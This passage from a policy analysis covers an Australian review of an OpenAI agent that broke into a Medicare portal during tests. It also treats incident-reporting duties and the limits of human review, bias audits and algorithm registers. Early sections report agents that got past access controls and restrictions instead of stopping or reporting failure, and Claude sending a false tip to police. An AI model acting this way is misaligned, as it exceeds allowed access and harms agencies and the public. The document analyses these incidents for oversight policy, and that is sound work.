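Albanese's own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), ran a rapid review of the incident with several other agencies. On 10 November, the government published only the recommendations. The full text, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, came out later.

The reviewers called the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate, though they found the company constructive afterwards. They also criticised the government. Its procedures for cyber incidents are designed for deliberate attacks, and officials were unsure how new this case was. As a result, nobody considered its wider implications early on, and the technical agencies were slow to involve the rest of government. The reviewers urged agencies to retire old technology and to connect fewer systems to the internet. They thought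 the incident mattered less for its immediate damage to computer systems than for revealing how poorly prepared Australia was.

One reason for caution is that Services Australia helped conduct the review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". But Services Australia had not found the break-in during the 83 days before the email, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's warning.

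In 2024 federal auditors rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" and thought the agency poorly placed to keep services running after a major breach, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations the auditors made to it, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The audit was about major breaches and this one was minor, so the audit doesn't show that better preparation would have caught the agent.

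### Taking away each fault

If the harm is the break-in, the late email did not cause it, because the agent had finished long before anyone could have written one. The break-in would not have happened if the model had been tested offline, for instance on saved copies of websites, or if it had reported that it could not find the figures when it met an obstacle. Each of these faults gets a share of 100%, like the lightning and the match in Halpern's wet forest. The weakness in the portal also gets 100%, since the statistics institute's access controls did keep the agent out.

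Some of these faults are easier to avoid than others. OpenAI could have kept an experimental model with fewer safeguards off the live internet. Nobody can simply decide how a model will behave, and the reviewers expect advanced systems to remain hard to predict and control. For the June tests, then, live internet access is the most useful explanation of what went wrong. Customers want commercial agents to use real websites, so for those agents the model's conduct matters more.

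Detection could have prevented the break-in only if it had caught the agent within minutes. The agent had already tried to get past the access controls at the statistics institute, so a monitor that stopped the run then would have kept it away from the Medicare portal.

Slow detection does pass the test for another harm. Services Australia could not repair the weakness or replace the credentials until it knew about the break-in. That took 88 days, from 19 June until staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. About 61% of that time passed before OpenAI had documented the break-in, 33% while it prepared to tell the agency, and 6% while the agency read and checked the email. No evidence has emerged that anyone else used the weakness in those months, so this harm may have remained only a risk. The portal was presumably just as weak before June, and without the AI agent's break-in, Services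 Australia might still not know.

Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to tell the government. By these figures, OpenAI took almost twice as long to notice the intrusion as to report it, so even if it had emailed the right person as soon as it knew, the report would still have been nearly eight weeks late.

### Anthropic's false tip

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 6 October its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Three days later Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal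 but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In the case that caused the most anger, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police had a stronger reason than Albanese to complain about the delay. An agent that reads files has done most of its damage by the time it leaves, whereas a false tip can keep misleading detectives until somebody withdraws it. If an officer had believed this one, two months would have been long enough to waste a lot of work or put an innocent person under suspicion, and late detection would probably have been the main cause of the harm. Because the tip was labeled as spam, it did little harm, and the anger was mostly about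 what could have happened.

### What the recommendations cover

The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and said it had started work on them. Several address the late report. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misbehaving models as well as cyber incidents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them. Recommendation 1 is closer contact with AI companies, including staff exchanges, which might help the next warning reach someone who is expecting it.

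Recommendation 8, on criminal law, covers the model's conduct. Under one option, a company would commit an offence if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This is meant to close a gap in legal responsibility. Ministers had hoped to bring charges over the Medicare break-in but were unsure who was legally responsible, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

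The proposals address live internet access during tests less directly. A court might decide that the "reasonable steps" in the proposed offence included keeping a poorly safeguarded model offline. The government is separately considering requiring AI companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development, which could cover internal tests. For now, the companies have acted on their own. OpenAI says it has tightened its network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls that block live internet access, but it could loosen these without anyone's permission.

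Press coverage made the plans sound more settled than they are. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the rules will require companies to report breaches. Albanese announced a new regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not notify the government rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the recommendation the government accepted is only to consider mandatory reporting, and ministers do not plan to bring a bill to parliament until 2027, so for now Australian agencies depend on companies choosing to warn them.

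### What a duty to report could do

Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A law requiring OpenAI to report an incident within three days of finding it would have helped somewhat with the June break-in. Services Australia would have had the warning by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did, but still 57 days after the break-in, because the deadline would not have started until OpenAI found the incident.

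A duty to report incidents could reward companies for not looking for them. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for others. A company that never searched its old runs would save that money and have nothing to report. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor. The government's list of possible obligations comes close to this, since it includes identifying serious risks and allowing independent evaluation of models.

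Penalties can discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Australia already limits how officials can use information that companies share about cyber incidents, to encourage reporting, and recommendation 4 would extend similar protection to AI incidents. But if the failure-to-prevent offence becomes law, a prompt and detailed report could be evidence against the company that sent it. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He may be right that fines are too weak, but parliament would then have to decide whether an honest report protects the sender. Limiting the offence to companies that hide an incident, or that never monitored their models, would avoid most of the conflict.

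The government also needs people who can act on a report. OpenAI's email was detailed enough for Services Australia to find the weakness, but it sat unread for a day and a half and took over a week to reach the officials who coordinate cyber security. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would test the models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked how anyone would tell whether those people had "the capability to do the job".

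## Human review and bias audits as the common remedies

People in these cases often complain that a machine made the decision or that it was biased. Lawmakers usually answer the first complaint with human review and the second with a bias audit, which tests a tool's results for differences between groups. Each remedy helps only if the fault it addresses caused much of the harm and the people applying it can do the job.

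### What the rules on human review require

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. With several exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. On a literal reading, an agency can avoid the rule by having an official click "approve".

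The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, sets stricter duties for high-risk uses of AI, including some in hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override them and stop them. According to *Better together*, a legal study of the article, overseers must also be able to respond to anomalies, possibly including unfair results. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police.

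In 2026 the EU amended the Act to delay these duties. Those for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the changes were described in terms of "burden reduction" and competitiveness, and thinks the EU has mostly gained time.

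The Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging or England's grading formula.

### Green's case against human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the main challenge to such rules. Green, who also co-wrote the online experiment on how people use risk scores, examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that staff must have discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

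Green argues that people cannot do the checking that any of these rules assume. An official who approves everything satisfies the first kind of rule. The right to request human review after a decision helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the harm has begun. Discretion fails because people tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias). Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges err in the other direction by overriding risk scores, usually for the worse.

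Under rules that require "meaningful" human review, reviewers must be able to override the tool, understand it and weigh all the other information. But studies have found that explaining a tool's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists after training. Reviewers are also poorly matched to the task, because the agency asks them to catch the mistakes of a tool it bought for predicting better than they do.

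Second, Green argues that review rules make bad tools acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it must never change a sentence. Review rules also shift blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the clerk who operates it.

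Green proposes that agencies justify each tool in writing before using it, with evidence that it suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

This is a strong case against relying on review alone, but some human checks help. In Michigan, fraud findings held up far more often when an investigator had also handled them than when the computer had made them alone. A person can also notice facts that a tool has no field for, such as the brilliance of a student at a weak school, but this helps only if the rules let that person act on them.

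### Evidence since 2022

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested human review in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some participants had no AI. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed it as readily as others followed the fair one.

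The participants had a financial reason to do so, since their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic model for hiring was right 91% of the time, against 85% for the fair one. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The fair AI reduced bias by sex but not by nationality, so using a fairer tool did not fully correct its users' bias either.

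Other studies have found that people reduce a tool's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored recruiters' shortlists on how evenly they treated men and women, with higher scores for more balanced lists. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and recruiters who reviewed them raised this to 0.791. Recruiters who searched by themselves scored 0.813, so review made up most of the difference. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Their decisions cut the gap between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

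It is hard to say which kind of result is typical. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a reviewer was wrong to follow a tool requires knowing the right answer. In hiring, there often isn't one. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, concluded that just adding a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

Human review of face matches is easier to study, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of photographs, most of which commercial software had wrongly matched. When the software was set to wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, people missed under 10% of its errors. When the setting was a hundred times stricter, they missed over 20%, because the strangers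 the software still matched looked very alike.

The strict setting is still much safer overall. Among a million pairs of strangers, a program that wrongly matches one in 1,000 makes 1,000 errors, and reviewers would miss about 85 of them. At the strict setting of one in 100,000, it makes ten errors, and reviewers would miss about two. The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. They worked without knowing what the software had decided, and a police officer who does know may do worse.

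### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 somebody stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police for a facial recognition search. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that the system searched 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, and that an examiner chose the ninth. The photo was from an expired driver's licence belonging to Robert Williams, a Black man who had been nowhere near the shop.

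Police put Williams's picture in a photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and knew the thief only from the same poor video. The detective who applied for the arrest warrant left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak this evidence was. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours.

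It was the first publicly reported arrest of this kind, and much of the anger was about race. One ACLU headline was "Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can't Tell Black People Apart". The complaint had a basis, since federal tests had found that most algorithms made more false matches for some racial groups than for others. According to the ACLU of Michigan, all three people known to have been wrongly arrested in Detroit after a face recognition search are Black.

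Detroit's police chief blamed the officers instead, saying on television, "What failed was a horrible investigation." Green thinks this understated the chief's responsibility, because the department's leaders had chosen the tool and the chief admitted its matches were wrong 96% of the time. The lawsuit also alleged that the department had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained its officers.

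This case did have human review. An examiner, a witness, a detective and a magistrate each dealt with the match before the arrest, but the last three had little or no evidence independent of it.

### How a lead becomes an identification

A photo lineup that follows a facial recognition search is not the independent evidence it appears to be, because the software has already picked the stranger who looks most like the culprit. The larger the collection of photos it searches, the closer the resemblance.

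Argueta and colleagues measured the effect with 104 participants, who first learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of others. They then saw a lineup of six photographs, one at a time. The lineups below replaced the man with the closest look-alike that software had found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The other five photographs stayed the same.

| Photographs searched | Picked the look-alike | Picked one of the other five | Said he was absent |
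|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| About 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Picking the look-alike can lead straight to an arrest, while picking any of the other five does little harm in practice because police know those people are innocent. The participants were students who had just studied the face for several minutes, so a real witness might do better or worse. Police collections are far larger than 24,000. Even software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million would produce about 49 false matches in a search of 49 million photographs.

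A rough way to separate the two faults is to suppose that the software had been equally accurate for every race. It would still have returned a list of look-alikes, because this kind of search ranks the nearest faces whether or not the culprit is among them. Different innocent people would have been at risk, and many would still have been Black, since Detroit's own data showed that police used the system almost exclusively on Black suspects.

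If police had needed independent evidence before a lineup or an arrest, most of the known wrongful arrests would probably not have happened. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the robbery victim's description of the culprit didn't mention pregnancy. A man named Dillon lived five hours from the Florida restaurant where the suspect was a "regular", and a search of number-plate records found no trace of his car nearby, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. Treating a face recognition match as an identification is a main cause of the known arrests. Unequal accuracy may have determined who some of the victims were, but nobody has published the search records that would show how many. Banning police use of the software, which the ACLU prefers, would have prevented all of these arrests, but police would also lose the leads that turn out to be right.

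### Detroit's rules and the cases since

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 and paid $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. Under the settlement:

- police may not arrest anyone solely because of a match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one;
- they may not hold a lineup at all without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime;
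- officers must have training, including on the higher error rates for people of colour;
- the department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the terms for four years. The rule on lineups matters most. After Williams's arrest, the department had already required three sign-offs and declared that a match was only a tip, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Police still arrested Woodruff in February 2023, after the victim picked her from a lineup built on a match. The sign-offs added more human review, but police could still treat an identification from such a lineup as proof.

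Indiana passed a similar lineup rule that took effect statewide in 2026. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known arrests. There is no federal equivalent.

By June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match (ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026)). Most are Black, but Dillon, the Florida man, is white, and the best-ranked algorithms now show very small racial gaps, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained an arrest warrant. Her lawsuit alleges that they had no evidence beyond the match (McConvey (2026), *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Fifteen is surely too low a count,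 because an innocent person may never learn that a software match led to their arrest.

A written policy is not enough. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a forged cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. His complaint says the department's policy already treated face recognition matches as leads only. In November 2026 a federal judge let his case against the detective go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The ruling gives officers a personal reason to check matches, but, as Green warned, it puts the burden on the detective rather than on whoever bought the software.

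### New York City's audit law

The other standard remedy, the bias audit, got its first major test in hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

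The auditor compares the selection rates of each sex and racial group, as under the four-fifths rule. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The law also doesn't require evidence that the tool selects good employees, the gap that Raji and colleagues complained about.

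The city's rules also narrowed the law to tools whose score decides the matter alone, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer can say that its recruiters weigh the score along with other factors, and human review, a remedy for a different complaint, then exempts it from the bias audit.

In a 2024 study, a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the notices. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit. The team could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer might not have such a tool or might have decided that its tool didn't count.

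The city did little to check whether companies were complying. New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and three quarters of those calls never reached the department.

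Enforcement that relies on complaints is poorly suited to this problem. Lawsuits over hiring software are rare partly because applicants often don't know an employer used it, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The exception is a proposed class action against Workday, which sells such software and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

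An early bias audit could have exposed the Dutch childcare model's unequal treatment of foreigners years sooner, but it would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule. Robodebt's income averaging would have been just as unlawful if it had affected every group equally.

### Amsterdam's fair model

Amsterdam went much further than New York requires. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to pick out social assistance applications that warranted investigation, and after the childcare scandal it wanted the model to be fair. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025.

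The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and whether they had received benefits before, and left out sex and nationality. It was still biased in early tests, wrongly flagging people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers gave some past cases more weight and others less until the gap shrank. The city also sought outside advice, including from an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

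The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023. Caseworkers judged the same applications, and the investigators did not know whether a caseworker or the model had flagged a case. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did without being clearly better at choosing the right ones. The city dropped the model that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

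Part of the reversal may have been chance. If the model flagged one application in ten, that would be 160 people, or 80 in each of two equal groups. With so few people, a gap of ten percentage points between the groups' error rates can easily arise by chance. An audit of a small pilot, or a yearly audit of a small employer, may therefore miss a real bias or report a false one.

The fairness tests before launch were thorough but did not predict what happened in the live pilot. The pilot revealed the problem because the city had agreed to compare the model with its caseworkers and to stop if the results were poor. The model did not outperform the caseworkers, which would have been reason enough to drop it even if it had been perfectly fair. The city went back to its caseworkers, who may have biases of their own.

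### Public registers of algorithms

A third remedy, which addresses the complaint about secrecy, is a public list of the algorithms that governments use. The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending, counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations and found 5% of them in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Britain made entries in its own register compulsory for central government departments in early 2024, but parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records by January 2025. Both registers have grown since.

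A register entry can also give people false reassurance. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined the entry for Avola, a Dutch tool that helps caseworkers apply the rules on benefits. According to the register, Avola decides nothing automatically and a caseworker has the final say. The study calls this "a comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may defer to a tool that seems to simply apply the law.

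A complete register of algorithms would have exposed few of the cases here. The public already knew that England's exam regulator, American courts and Babylon used algorithms. SyRI had its own legislation, and the government hid its list of indicators, which an agency could also leave out of a register. The officials who kept income averaging out of the Cabinet paper on Robodebt would have been unlikely to describe it openly in a register.

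Registers are probably most useful for systems that have not yet caused public anger, and they might have helped in two Dutch cases. An accurate register entry for the childcare model would have listed Dutch citizenship as an indicator at a time when the office was telling parents almost nothing. The municipal fraud scorecard drew no organised campaign for about 18 years, and an entry might have given claimants and their union something to object to much earlier.

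### The remedies that few people adopt

The main causes in these cases point to four other safeguards.

The first is proof that a tool works before anyone depends on it, as in Amsterdam's pilot or Green's written justification. Babylon's app and Epic's sepsis alarm both lacked it. The second is a check that the law allows the calculation, which would have stopped Robodebt in 2015. The third is a penalty proportional to the mistake, so that a parent owes €100 for a missing €100. This limits the loss from any error, even when the tool, the clerk and the auditor have all failed.

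The fourth is an appeal that a person can win in time. People seldom win without seeing the evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) tabulates 15 disputes over government algorithms, mostly about benefits. The seven it counts as having full access to the evidence all ended in a remedy. Of the eight with partial or no access, three ended in a remedy and four were ongoing. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of access. The table counts SyRI as having full access, although the government never disclosed the model, and in Australia most of the evidence came out only after the scheme had ended.

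Outrage does little to explain why these safeguards were neglected, because protesters often asked for them. Robodebt's victims wanted the department to prove the debts it claimed they owed, Dutch parents wanted someone to read their documents, and English students wanted to show that they were exceptions.

Time pressure is a better explanation than public anger for why safeguards were dropped or delayed. Australia stopped having officers call employers because the calls took up their time, and Babylon put off randomised trials because they were slow. Commercial pressure has mattered too. The EU gave competitiveness as a reason for postponing its high-risk duties, and New York narrowed its audit law after employers and software companies objected to the draft rules. Neither change was a response to public anger.

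Public anger probably plays a smaller part, by letting officials choose which complaints to answer. An agency can add a reviewer or commission an audit without changing its savings target, penalties or legal theory. It would have to change them if it were required to prove its claims, keep penalties proportionate and offer proper appeals. Nobody has measured this effect, and Detroit is a counterexample. Williams's lawyers obtained the police department's records and questioned its officers under oath, and their settlement covered the lineups as well as the racial errors that had made headlines.
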